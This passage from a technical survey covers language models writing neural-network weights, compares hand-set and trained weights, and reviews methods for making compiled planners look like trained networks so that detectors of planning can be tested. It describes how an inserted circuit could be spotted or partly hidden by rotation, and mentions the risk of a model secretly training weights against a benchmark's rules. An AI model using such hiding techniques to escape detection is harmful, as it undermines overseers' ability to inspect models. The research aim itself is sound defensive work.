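Training used PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely when they earn more reward than expected. Astra's network clearly beat the trained one only at Breakout, where the trained network was probably weak. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) cites a well-tuned PPO network that averaged about 679 on the same game, though its scoring may have differed. The experiment shows that a language model can write the weights of a working player, but it doesn't show that this works better than training them.

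The rules were looser for Go on a 9-by-9 board. Astra wrote a network of 1.5 million weights with the help of Python and, in some versions of the experiment, could run the network up to 50 times. Astra played practice games, analysed its losses and edited the weights, according to Toumbourou's *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (2026). Maier reports that the version with 50 runs won 70% to 79% of its games against a PPO network of the same size, compared with 26% to 43% for the version without runs. Neither played against an established Go program.

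Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the MIT post presents such different set-ups as a single ability. Setting weights by reasoning alone is different from writing Python scripts and revising a network after seeing it lose. Garrido Merchán uses a stricter definition of weight-space programming, in which the writer isn't allowed to see any of the network's behaviour before finalising the weights, so the version with practice games wouldn't count.

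### The Turing Institute's replication

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London began a three-day replication the day after the post appeared. Their three Breakout networks from Astra scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra's networks averaged 66 on Asterix, a little above MIT's result, and 26 on Seaquest, about half of MIT's result for that game.

Astra might have memorized a Breakout network from its training data. To check this, Goworek and colleagues invented two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. A network Astra wrote for the normal game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them. The networks it wrote for the new versions averaged 515 on each, so Astra must have worked from the rules it was given.

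They also asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a short program. Astra again had one reply and no tools, and it saw none of the images. Its three networks got 49.6% of the test images right on average. A simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit got 82.0%, and a trained network with the same design as Astra's got 96.7%. The first layer of Astra's networks detected features such as strokes and loops, and the second compared them with hand-drawn versions of each digit. This worked fairly well for 0 and 1, but the networks recognized only about a fifth of the 9s.

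Language models can do much better on digits with feedback. Toumbourou gave Claude Fable 5.2 up to 50 attempts at a different small network and, after each one, reported its accuracy and typical confusions on 10,000 training images. The three resulting networks scored between 88% and 91%. Claude used about half of the attempts to take measurements, then built its classifier from those measurements. Much of the improvement therefore came from information about the data, which Astra did not have.

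Goworek and colleagues conclude that the models first design a program and then translate it into weights. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but its network scored only about 31. Astra's networks score between half and two-thirds as much as its programs. The networks' lower scores alone are weak evidence for the conclusion because, as Lehmann points out, any harder output format could produce the same gap. The Breakout network is stronger evidence. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero, and it uses 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two language models also independently translated it back into Python that chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

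This is mostly good news for people building planners. There are short programs for finding routes on a map, so the task is more like playing Breakout than recognizing digits.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) compares more models. Its 42 tasks cover reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks, and recognizing impossible edits. On the six writing tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.863 out of 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.829 and DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0. The benchmark's software checks for forbidden training or trial runs and gives suspicious attempts a score of zero until a person reviews them. A builder who wants ground truth needs similar checks, because a language model that secretly trained part of a network could no longer explain how that part works.

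### Do the written networks search?

Two of the six first-layer units in Astra's Breakout network track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column, and the network uses no information about the bricks.

A simplified version of this rule shows why no search is needed. Suppose the columns run from 0 to 9, and the ball is in column $x$, $h$ rows above the paddle, moving one column to the right and one row down per step. With $\sigma$ as the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, it lands in column

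$$s - 2\,\sigma(s - 9), \qquad s = x + h$$

as long as it hits at most one wall. From column 7 and a height of 5, $s$ is 12 and the ball lands in column 6. The formula gives the result of five steps of movement without going through them.

The network calculates a target and moves the paddle toward it, which the notes on search call control. It has options (left, right and stay), a prediction and a rule for choosing, but the prediction is about the ball and is the same for every option. The network never compares what would happen if the paddle moved left with what would happen if it moved right. Overwriting the predicted column would probably redirect the paddle, just as a new goal redirects the lookup twin.

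According to Maier, Astra's Go network tracks liberties (the empty points next to a group of stones), eyes (enclosed empty points that help a group survive) and groups in atari. A group in atari has one liberty left, so the opponent can capture it with the next move. These features substitute for looking ahead, because the network can recognize from the current position that a capture is possible without representing the position after it. Go is nevertheless a more likely place to find search, since strong Go programs have long relied on looking ahead.

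The 50 runs of the Go network almost certainly helped Astra build it. Maier reports that Astra wrote a separate network for each budget and that the players drew their moves from the networks' outputs without search, and Toumbourou describes practice games and edits. Garrido Merchán instead describes the runs as extra computation during play, which could have let the player look several moves ahead, but the other accounts make this unlikely.

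Takehi and colleagues released the networks and the complete logs, including prompts, code and summaries of Astra's reasoning. An audit of all 1,125 model turns confirmed that Astra had used only the permitted tools to build the networks. The audit does not show whether the Go network looks ahead, and Maier's description gives no sign that it does.

A ladder in Go would be a good test. One player keeps extending a threatened group and the other keeps putting it back in atari, so the stones run diagonally across the board. Whether the chase succeeds can depend on a single stone several moves away. An experimenter could add that stone and see whether the network still starts the chase. A network that relied only on the liberties of nearby groups would not change its move. Even if the move changed, the network might have stored the diagonal as a pattern, so the experimenter would also have to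 look inside the network for the intermediate positions.

Garrido Merchán's networks don't search either, and in most of the games small enough to check completely, they needed stored answers for some positions. These made up about 18 per 1,000 positions in tic-tac-toe and 136 per 1,000 in Dots and Boxes. His definition allows the writer to solve a game by exhaustive search beforehand and put the results into the weights. A request for a planner could therefore produce a network that does no search when it runs.

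Lehmann's study provides the closest evidence of a search written this way. Removing a part that the writer called a flood fill cut one network's success from 97% to zero. A flood fill spreads outwards from a starting cell, much like `spread` in the six-node planner.

### A language model or a compiler

Tracr produces only transformers, while language models have also written convolutional and recurrent networks. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports written weights that steer a real tractor. One of WeightBench's writing tasks is to move a working logic circuit from a simple network into a larger language model, which is similar to inserting a planner into one.

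| | Tracr | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The builder supplies | a RASP program | a description of the task, often with source code |
| The same request twice | gives the same weights | gives different weights, with Breakout scores from 307 to 550 |
| Agreement with the intended program | follows from the construction, within known limits | has to be tested |
| Names of internal variables | come from the compiler | come from the writer's description |

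The last two rows matter most for a known case. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) points out that Takehi and colleagues scored their written networks by results in sampled games. An average score can hide wrong moves in rare positions, and it doesn't reveal the mechanism. To understand the mechanism, the builder has only the writer's design notes, since OpenAI hides Astra's full reasoning. The notes on the Breakout network turned out to be accurate, but such notes are a hypothesis until someone tests them. Tracr's compiler, by contrast, uses the variable names when it sets the weights.

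Language models also seem to prefer tables. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked three of them to build networks that answer multiple-choice science questions. When the models could choose the design, all three stored written facts in a sparse table and looked up the best match. Claude Opus 5.5's first table got 50.8% right, while the small transformers it wrote got 36.1%. Tables suited the models because they could trace a wrong answer to one row and correct it. These questions call for stored facts more than planning, but a table is even easier to write for the six-node map, which has only 36 answers, so a language model asked for "a planner" might well return the lookup twin.

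The request should therefore put a map of about 20 nodes in the input, which rules out a lookup table. The builder should then test the network on maps that the writer never saw. The request could also specify where the network must store the goal and the distances after each round, so that the builder knows in advance where to make interchange interventions. If copying a distance from one run into another changed the next move as predicted, that would give the writer's account some support. The account still wouldn't be ground truth in the sense used here, because it would rest on testing the network and not only on its construction.

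For small planners, it may be better to have a language model write the planner in RASP or ALTA and let a compiler produce the weights. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, compares writing weights to writing machine code directly, which is impressive but usually worse than writing source code and compiling it. Language models were poor at RASP in 2024, but those that can write a Breakout network weight by weight would probably do much better. The builder could then read the program to see where the goal enters, and would need the model to write weights directly only for designs that no compiler supports.

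## How hand-set weights differ from trained ones

Even if training produced the same algorithm as the six-node planner, the weights would almost certainly be very different. This matters for detection methods because they analyze weights and activations without access to the program. Some of the differences are visible in the planner's own matrices, and others appear in a direct comparison of hand-set and trained weights in the same network.

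### The differences in the planner's matrices

The query-key matrix of the attention head for one round of `near` has 6,241 entries when written out over all 79 dimensions of the residual stream. Eighteen of them are 100, because Tracr multiplies each 1 in the neighbour matrix $N$ by 100. One entry is 50, for the start token, and the other 6,222 (99.7%) are exactly zero. The compiler writes a nonzero weight only where the program connects two variables. Training starts from random weights and adjusts all of them in small steps, so practically none ends up at exactly zero, even those that do nothing useful.

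Each feature also has its own dimension, since Tracr adds dimensions whenever a program needs them. A trained network has a fixed width, so training can save space by making features share dimensions, which is called superposition. The need for this depends on the task. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) left superposition out of their study in *InterpBench*, a collection of networks for testing interpretability methods, because networks with a single small task have too few features to show it. A trained network for the six-node map might not need superposition either.

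Tracr implements each operation in one part of the network, and no other part can take over if that part fails. Suppose the entry that lets node 1 attend to node 5 in the second round is set to zero. When the goal is node 4, the signal then reaches node 1 one round late, and node 1's distance becomes 3 instead of 2. Node 1 then selects node 2 as the next step, so the traveller takes three steps instead of two. A trained network might still work after such a change, because nothing in training removes a second part that does the same job. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, researchers found attention heads that take over when others are switched off.

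Training could not restore the deleted entry. At node 1, nodes 1 and 2 still score 100, but node 5 now scores 0, so its share of the attention is $e^{-100}/2$, or about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. Training changes a score in proportion to its effect on the output. If $A$ is a position's share and $s$ its score, the effect on the share is

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial s} = A(1 - A)$$

which is as tiny as the share itself. Such extreme scores aren't even necessary. By hand calculation, the planner would still give all 36 right answers with a factor of 10 instead of 100. Tracr uses 100 because a larger number costs the compiler nothing. Training starts with small weights and gains less and less from sharpening the attention further, so it has little reason to go that far.

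The compiler leaves out anything the output doesn't depend on, whereas training favours anything that lowers the error, including rules of thumb that help in only a few cases. Training may keep these rules even after a better method has made them redundant.

### Written and learned weights in the same network

The best measurements come from Lehmann's study of game-playing networks, mentioned in the section on goals. It uses 20 families of unpublished puzzle games, so the language models that wrote the weights couldn't recall solutions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and must complete each level in a limited number of moves. Each family has 6 to 12 levels, and about half of these, always including the last, stayed hidden until the final test.

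The player is a convolutional network with 57,289 weights and the same design for every game. The language models received the game's source code, from which Lehmann had removed the hidden levels and all solving routines. The rules prohibited them from training the network, searching for good weights or simulating the game while setting the weights. They either had a single reply or could revise the weights up to three times after learning how the network had done on the visible levels. Lehmann also trained the same network on the visible levels in several ways:

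| How the network got its weights | Success on hidden levels |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra wrote them in one reply | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra wrote them with feedback | 56% |
| Training to imitate an exact planner | 11% |
| Training to imitate a language model's Python program | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | 8% |
| Training to imitate the planner, hidden levels included | 90% |

The last row gives the success rate on levels the network had trained on, not on new ones. Training found weights that reach 90% success on those levels, so the network's design doesn't explain the poor results in the three rows above.

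Lehmann points out that the comparison is unequal. The writers could read the rules of each game, while the learners saw only 15 to 30 starting positions and variations on them. The gap between 56% and 11% therefore reflects the value of the source code more than the difference between writing and learning. The gap isn't a reason to write weights either, since the four strongest language models also wrote ordinary Python programs for the games, and these solved 97% to 100% of the hidden levels.

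Changing the games' appearance affected Astra's written weights much less than the learned ones. Each game comes in several visual styles with the same rules but different colours and shapes. On levels from its own training, the network that had learned to imitate the planner solved 92% in familiar styles and 13% in new ones, while Astra's written weights solved 79% and 78%. The difference may come from the first layers. In the written networks, 73% of the channels that read colour apply the same pattern to many colours or repeat one detector for several of them. In a learned network, every channel reads all 16 colours and uses a different pattern for each. Even the learned network with 90% success dropped to 26% when Lehmann swapped the colours in a way it had never seen.

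### Programs in the form of a network

In another part of the study, the writers could also design the network. The four strongest models solved between 68% and 90% of the hidden levels. In their networks, 93% of the weights are zero, and 90% of the nonzero weights are small integers, such as 1 and −1, or powers of two. For written weights in the fixed design, the figures are 97% and 86%. The logic is often easy to recognize. For example, the networks compute "not $x$" as $1 - \min(\sigma(x), 1)$, with $\sigma$ as in the planner's threshold step, and "and" as a product. About 70% of the networks contain a loop with a fixed number of passes.

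Language models wrote these networks, but the weights have the same sparse, on-off character as those in Tracr's compiled networks. The study's rules probably contributed to this, since a writer who can't fit weights to data has to choose them by reasoning, and round numbers are easier to reason about. But Lehmann also found the pattern outside the study. In 21 networks that another project's models had written for language tasks, 99% of the weights were zero and 95% of the rest were simple numbers of this kind.

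Each step also has a definite location. For five of the strongest networks with the fixed design, Lehmann wrote down what should happen if he removed the parts that the writers had named, and then removed them. Fourteen of the 17 predictions were right. Removing the flood fill described in the previous section cut success in a maze game from 97% to zero. In a harder game, removing a part that the writer had described as value propagation cut success from 100% to 4%. Neither network had a backup for the missing part.

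### Noise and further training

Lehmann then added random noise to every weight in 18 written networks. Without noise, they solved 51% of the hidden levels. With noise one ten-millionth the typical size of the weights, which is about the last digit a 32-bit number can hold, they solved 31%. With noise of one ten-thousandth, they solved 5%. When the smallest noise was added only to the non-zero weights, they still solved 45%, so most of the loss came from weights that should have been exactly zero.

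Hand-set weights often rely on large multipliers and exact cancellations. In the six-node planner, for example, the threshold step subtracts 91.67 from 92.67 to get 1, so an error of 1% in either number could move the result close to 0 or 2. Noise of $10^{-7}$ would do no harm there. The game networks are probably more sensitive because they repeat one block 128 times per move. If an error of $10^{-7}$ grows tenfold with each pass, it reaches 1 after seven passes.

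Trained networks usually tolerate much larger errors, such as bfloat16's rounding of up to about 0.4% per weight, although rounding leaves zeros untouched.

This fragility also makes it hard to train a written network further. On six of the games, a single PPO update reduced the success rate of Astra's networks from 61% to 2%. Random changes of the same size as PPO's early updates did about as much damage, so the problem was the size of the change, not its direction.

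Hand-set weights can be less fragile than this. When the prompt asked for weights that could withstand noise, Astra's networks solved 60% of the hidden levels without noise and 53% with noise of 0.001. That is about 10,000 times the noise that had nearly halved the success of its standard networks. GPT-6.1 Sol also produced robust networks, but Claude Opus 5.5 didn't. PPO still ruined the robust networks, because its first update changed them 10 to 100 times as much as it had changed the standard ones.

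Lehmann also trained Astra's network designs from random weights. The trained networks solved 1% of the hidden levels, compared with 89% for the same designs with Astra's weights. In 9 of the 20 designs, at least 99% of the weights received no training signal at the start, because an early on-off step blocked it. Longer training or a better starting point might have helped. Still, a design that works very well with hand-set weights can be nearly useless for training, so trained planners won't necessarily share the layout of compiled ones.

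### The Sokoban network as a contrast

The Sokoban network from the first section is the best-documented trained planner to compare with hand-set weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe many of its oddities in *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of that study. The network runs its three layers three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board.

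The Sokoban network stores its plan in channels that stand for directions. If a channel for "box moves right" is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there, and a route is a chain of such squares. The six-node planner's `next_node` also holds one next step per place, but it stores each step only once. The Sokoban network has six channels just for moving a box down, spread across different layers, with some holding moves for the near future and others holding later ones. Many channels also store the value for one square a square or two away from it, an offset that a compiler would have no reason to introduce.

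A textbook search for Sokoban tracks the whole state, meaning the positions of the player and all the boxes, and works out the new state after each imagined push. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such state in the network they studied. The network works out a route for each box separately, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first box has passed. A detection method that looked for a single variable holding the state of the imagined board would therefore miss the network's planning.

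The Sokoban network uses the strength of its direction channels to represent how good a route is, so it has no separate variable for this either. Stronger directions suppress weaker ones at the same square, and a route that runs into a wall picks up negative values, which spread back along it. Each layer has its own version of the plan and its own values. These values pass back and forth along a route until they settle, whereas each `distance` variable in the six-node planner gets its value in one step and keeps it. In the slides for a later talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this "sort of a value function".

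Even the trained network's tendency to choose short routes has no clear location. The values don't depend on a route's length (see the first section), but the network tends to choose whichever route connects to the target first, and shorter routes usually connect sooner. In the compiled planner, this tendency comes from the `- 1` in `closer`, which a builder can find and change.

Some parts of the network remain unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues call the 21 channels without a label "heuristics", because they sometimes matter and seem to be more active on difficult levels. The routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets when these are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart, but the researchers don't identify the cause.

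Damaging the plan did less harm to the trained network than to the written maze player. When the researchers erased what the 59 plan channels had carried over from earlier moves, the share of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, so the network also needs some information from outside the plan. The comparison with the flood fill is only rough, because this test erased the channels' memory but still let them compute a new plan from the current board.

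### Whether clean networks are a fair test

Researchers disagree about how much a test on a network like the six-node planner is worth. Gupta and colleagues consider the clean weights a "very concrete threat to the validity" of such tests, because developers can't use them to adapt a method to the networks it is meant for. To support this, they tested a method that removes the parts of a network that seem not to matter, and measured how accuracy changed as it removed more. In 11 randomly chosen tasks, networks that they had retrained to look more natural gave results closer to those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's networks did. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses the retrained networks for this reason.

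A detector meant to find search could instead learn to recognize clean weights. If a benchmark contains compiled planners and, as negative examples, trained networks that don't plan, a script that counts zeros in the weights would get a perfect score without detecting search. The script would fail if the benchmark also included lookup twins, which are just as sparse as the planners. But a method that can find a goal only if the goal has its own dimensions could still pass every test on compiled planners and then miss the targets in the Sokoban network.

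Lindner and colleagues call passing a test on a compiled network a minimum bar because they accept that it proves little. These clean networks are useful because failing on them is informative. A goal stored in its own few dimensions, without overlap or noise, is about as easy to find as a goal can be. If a method that overwrites internal values can't find it there, its developers have little reason to trust the method on a network that stores the same information in several layers at once.

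Some failures, however, have nothing to do with the method's ability to find goals. A common way to measure the importance of an input is the gradient, which is how much the output changes when the input changes very slightly. In the six-node planner, the threshold step blocks this signal. Its two units are off when the average is practically 0, and their slopes cancel for all the other averages that occur:

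$$100 - 100 = 0$$

The attention in the last layer is so sharp that tiny changes have practically no effect there either. A gradient-based method would therefore assign the goal almost no importance, although moving the "G" changes the route. The same method could work well on a trained network, because training also relies on gradients and can't produce a planner whose steps block them.

The objection is strongest against developing a method on clean networks. If developers build the method on trained networks and then test it unchanged on the planner, they cannot have fitted it to the planner's zeros. A failure should then count against the method unless they can trace it to a specific property of hand-set weights. For a gradient-based method, they could check this by recompiling the planner with a smaller attention factor and a smoother threshold.

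## Making compiled planners resemble trained networks

In the six-node planner, every feature has its own dimension, nearly all the weights are zero, and there is no layer normalization. Researchers have developed several methods for making compiled networks more like trained ones in some of these respects. The methods that involve training produce the closest resemblance, but afterwards the builder can't be sure that the network still follows the program.

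### Rotating the residual stream

The simplest treatment changes only the axes. The builder picks a random rotation matrix $Q$, multiplies every matrix that writes to the residual stream by $Q$, and multiplies every matrix that reads from it by the transpose $Q^\top$, which undoes the rotation. A reading matrix $W$ then gives the same result as before:

$$(WQ^\top)(Qh) = Wh$$

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vector (1, 0) means that the goal is node 4. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). The weights that read the first dimension also change from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), so their dot product with the vector is still 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

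The rotated planner gives the same answers, apart from tiny rounding errors. The builder loses no knowledge of the mechanism, because multiplying by $Q^\top$ recovers every labelled dimension, so all the tests for the original planner still work. A detector without $Q$ has to work with very different weights, since practically all 6,241 entries of the query-key matrix for `near` are now non-zero. Lindner and colleagues consider the original alignment unrealistic because it lets a researcher interpret a compiled network just by looking at its residual stream.

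Rotation doesn't add superposition. The 79 features are still at right angles, and a linear probe can find them as easily as before. The hidden units of the feed-forward layers are also unchanged, because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately and the builder can't rotate them. Multiplying a reading matrix by an earlier layer's writing matrix cancels the rotation, which recovers the zeros and shows which parts of the network connect.

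The planner has no normalization, so any rotation works. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it is harmless once the builder folds the gains into the matrices that read the result. Layer normalization also subtracts the mean, which would turn (0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0) and erase the goal. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking language models, avoids this by moving the subtraction into the writing matrices and using RMSNorm instead. Some networks also normalize a layer's output, with separate gains, before adding it to the residual stream, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that rotation changes what these networks compute.

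### Compressing it into fewer dimensions

To create superposition, Lindner and colleagues squeezed compiled networks into narrower residual streams. They trained one matrix $W$, which compresses everything the layers write from $D$ dimensions to $d$, and used its transpose to expand what the layers read. They froze all the other weights. A layer therefore reads $WW^\top h$ instead of $h$, and the entries of $WW^\top$ show how much each variable leaks into the others. The training loss has two parts:

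$$L = L_{\text{out}} + \sum_i \big\lVert h_i(x) - \hat h_i(x) \big\rVert^2$$

The first part compares the final outputs of the original and compressed networks. The second compares their outputs at each layer, to keep the compressed network close to the program.

The first example was the program that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss in performance. At 8 dimensions, the variables that matter for the answer mostly kept their own dimensions, the tokens "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, and the position numbers overlapped. The token "x" and the program's test for it, which held nearly the same information, shared part of their space.

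Compression worked less well in the second example, sorting. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the compiled network's, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. The difference came from how the two networks encode each number's place in the sorted list. The compiled network has a separate dimension for each place, while the compressed one seems to store the place as a single number. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler's labels are then no longer exact ground truth.

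The same could easily happen to the planner's `distance`, whose values are also ordered. The planner may also be harder to compress than the sorting program, because `spread` averages over several neighbours and must attend to them equally. With Tracr's factor of 100, a leak of 0.1 can raise one neighbour's score from 100 to 110, which gives that neighbour practically all the attention. A leak of 0.1 into a `share` of zero would also exceed the threshold and mark an unreached node as reached. The builder should therefore compile the planner with a factor of 10 before compressing it.

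Compression also makes interventions less precise, since copying one variable disturbs any others that overlap with it. It leaves much of the original structure in place. Gupta and colleagues point out that all-zero components remain after compression, and the planner has six of these.

A builder could instead design the superposition by hand. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a layer that computes "and" for every pair of features with far fewer hidden units than pairs, as long as few features are active at once. The planner's `place` consists of such pairs. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) replaced a small trained network's codes with hand-designed ones, which raised its loss by only 10% to 20%. The builder would still know the mechanism, having designed it, but the network would only approximate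 the program. With only 30 pairs, the planner may be too small to benefit much.

### Training a new network to match the program

InterpBench, the collection of test networks by Gupta and colleagues, uses the compiled network only as a model for training another one. The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, where Tracr usually needs one or two. Each head of the compiled network corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each feed-forward layer to the one in the same place. All the new network's weights come from training. In simplified form, the loss is

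$$\ell\big(y_b,\, N(b)\big) + \ell\big(A^{V \leftarrow s}(b),\, N^{L \leftarrow s}(b)\big) + w\,\ell\big(y_b,\, N^{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here $y_b$ is the correct answer for input $b$, and the rest of the notation is the same as for interchange interventions. The first term rewards correct answers. The second rewards the network for responding as the program does when the trainer copies a component's value from another run. The third term, which is new, penalizes the network if the answer changes when the trainer copies the value of a component $U$ that has no counterpart in the program. Without this term, components outside the program still influenced the output.

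Of the collection's 86 networks, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of a mechanism found in GPT-2 for working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until they passed every intervention on held-out inputs, which usually took one to eight hours on one graphics card. They show a comparison of weights for the program that counts "x" tokens. The weights in the new network's first feed-forward layer had almost the same distribution as those in an ordinarily trained network, while Tracr's were very different. However, the new networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had to score perfectly.

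The builder of such a network knows which component holds which variable but not how the component stores or calculates it. In a planner, the head for `near` would have to deliver the right information about neighbours, but its weights would not have to contain the map. Some outputs also changed when Gupta and colleagues set components outside the program to zero, but not when they replaced those components' values with their averages. This may be because the third term allows these components to add a constant that the rest of the network relies on. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that researchers widely regard setting components to zero as an unreliable test.

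The six-node planner is too small for this method. It has six valid inputs and 12 active components, so there are only 432 combinations of base input, source input and component to train on. A network could memorize the correct output for each without propagating distances. The builder should first put the map into the input, with one token per node that lists its neighbours and says whether it is the goal. A six-node map then requires 64 different tokens and allows 196,608 inputs, more than the 20,000 to 120,000 that Gupta and colleagues sampled for each network. The program would also need a rule for breaking ties and five rounds, because the longest possible route has five steps.

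Sun and Toneva used this technique for the 600 networks in their comparison of sorting and counting. All of them reached at least 96% accuracy, but that still allows errors the program would never make, so a builder should rerun the planner's tests on every variant.

### Distilling the program into a language model

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, fine-tuned a pretrained language model, GPT-2-large, to carry a compiled program's variables in its residual stream. They added up three losses with equal weight. One rewards correct answers on the task, and another keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to those of the original. The third compares the model with the compiled network after each of the program's layers:

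$$L_{\text{program}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \Big(1 - \cos\big(P h_i^{\text{model}},\; h_i^{\text{compiled}}\big)\Big)$$

The matrix $P$, also learned during training, translates the language model's vectors into the program's labelled dimensions. After the last of these layers, Vergara-Browne and Soto kept only the part of each vector that $P$ reads. They replaced the rest with the corresponding part of a vector from another example, so that the model could not rely on it.

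They tried three programs and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning:

| Task | With the program | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Checking brackets of several types | 99.9% | 100% |
| Counting the letter "x" | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Adding two numbers | 95.0% | 99.7% |

The model's ability to predict other text barely changed. Adding noise to the directions that $P$ reads did much more damage than adding it to random directions, so the model does use those directions. The noise test doesn't show whether the model combines the variables as the program does, and tests on unfamiliar inputs suggest that it often doesn't. On bracket sequences three times as long as in training, the injected model scored 98.5% and the ordinarily fine-tuned model 88.6%. But the injected model scored 2.8% on letter sequences three times as long and 0.9% on sums of four-digit numbers, both slightly worse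 than ordinary fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model doesn't represent the program's variables on inputs that are very different from its training data.

Of the trained treatments, this would be the most realistic setting for a planner, but we would be least certain of the planner's mechanism. If no search were detected, that result might be correct, because fine-tuning might have replaced the search with a shortcut.

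### Adding exact circuits to pretrained models

Several papers from November 2026 avoid this uncertainty by leaving the pretrained weights almost unchanged and adding a circuit beside them. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) put a calculator for six-digit numbers into two language models, Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. The circuit has its own dimensions in the residual stream, 1,140 in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen, in addition to the original 2,560.

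The main difficulty was RMSNorm, which multiplies the residual stream by a factor that changes with every token and layer. Sah's circuit therefore carries a reference value alongside each number. If normalization turns a value of 0.25 and a reference of 1 into 0.1 and 0.4, the ratio is still 0.25, and a set of hidden units with different scales recovers it. This avoids the problem that normalization would cause for the planner's threshold. The extra dimensions also change the average that RMSNorm divides by, so Sah multiplied the gains of Granite's original dimensions by $\sqrt{2560/3700} \approx 0.83$.

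Adding the circuit raised the share of answers that began with the right number from 16% to 97% in Granite and from 47% to 99.5% in Qwen. The models predicted ordinary text about as well as before, and the circuits never switched on in 11,134 texts that did not need them. The circuits have 1.33 million and 2.39 million non-zero weights, less than 0.06% of each expanded model.

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, added a small trained network to a language model instead of a program. They trained a story generator under rules that keep its calculations to small whole numbers and on-off units, then compiled it into 40 extra layers before the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The vectors grew from 1,024 to 5,632 dimensions, and the combined model's file takes up 18.1 GB. In 300-character test runs, the combined model produced the same characters as the generator on its own. This method copies a network's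 weights without explaining them, so someone who compiled a trained planner this way would know which layers contained it but not how it planned.

The additions can also fit inside the existing layers. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write extra attention heads and hidden units for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each with a gate that stays at exactly zero unless the prompt has the right form. One task was to decide whether a series of moves and turns leads back to the start. Nine of ten attempts produced a circuit, and all nine answered every test question correctly. A typical one had about 700 hidden units and fewer than a dozen heads. Across all tasks in this part of the study, 5 of 50 attempts hit the 12-hour limit, and 4 of the 45 finished circuits had small side effects on other text. Some circuits also depended on the wording of the question,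 and the accuracy of one for tracking seven objects fell to 77% on rephrased questions.

### Adding a planner the same way

The circuit for moves and turns is the closest of these to a planner because it computes where a route leads, so it has a model of consequences. But it checks only the one route it is given, with no alternatives to choose from.

A small planner should fit into a model like Granite, which has 40 layers. The C-RASP design, which searches in the feed-forward layers, would suit language models better than the Tracr version because language models use causal masking. Sah proves that one layer of the kind these models use can't produce an on-off step for every normalization factor, so Sah's method uses two. The three rounds and the final choice would then take roughly ten layers, plus some for reading the prompt.

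The planner would be easy to spot, however, because its extra dimensions would not match the model's published size. Sah lists other signs, such as blocks of weights with no connection to the rest, weights that are either zero or large, and extreme constants that hold gates shut. Rotating the enlarged residual stream would hide the blocks but not the width, and it would require folding in the gains first. When Sah rotated the dimensions by 30 degrees in a control experiment, Granite could no longer predict text or do any arithmetic. Rivadeneira Quintero's method adds no width, but the extra heads and units are visible, and the model needs special code to run them.

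To test detectors, the builder can leave these signs visible and add a lookup twin, with the same extra width and about as many non-zero weights, to a second copy of the language model. Both copies then show the signs, so a detector can't use them to tell which copy contains the planner.

Nobody knows everything the language model around the circuit does, so if a detector reports a goal outside the circuit, the builder can't tell whether the report is false. Also running the detector on the original model, without the circuit, would show which findings have nothing to do with the planner.

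### Which treatments to use first

| Treatment | Realism | Certainty about the mechanism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Dense weights, no superposition | Complete | A few matrix multiplications |
| Compression | Some superposition, empty components remain | Needs testing, since variables may change form | Training one matrix |
| InterpBench | Weights similar to those of trained networks | Known for whole components, not inside them | One to eight hours on one graphics card |
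| Tracr-Injection | A real language model throughout | Weak outside the training data | Fine-tuning a language model |
| Added circuit | A real language model around an artificial circuit | Complete for a compiled circuit, not for the model around it | Much design work and often a larger model |

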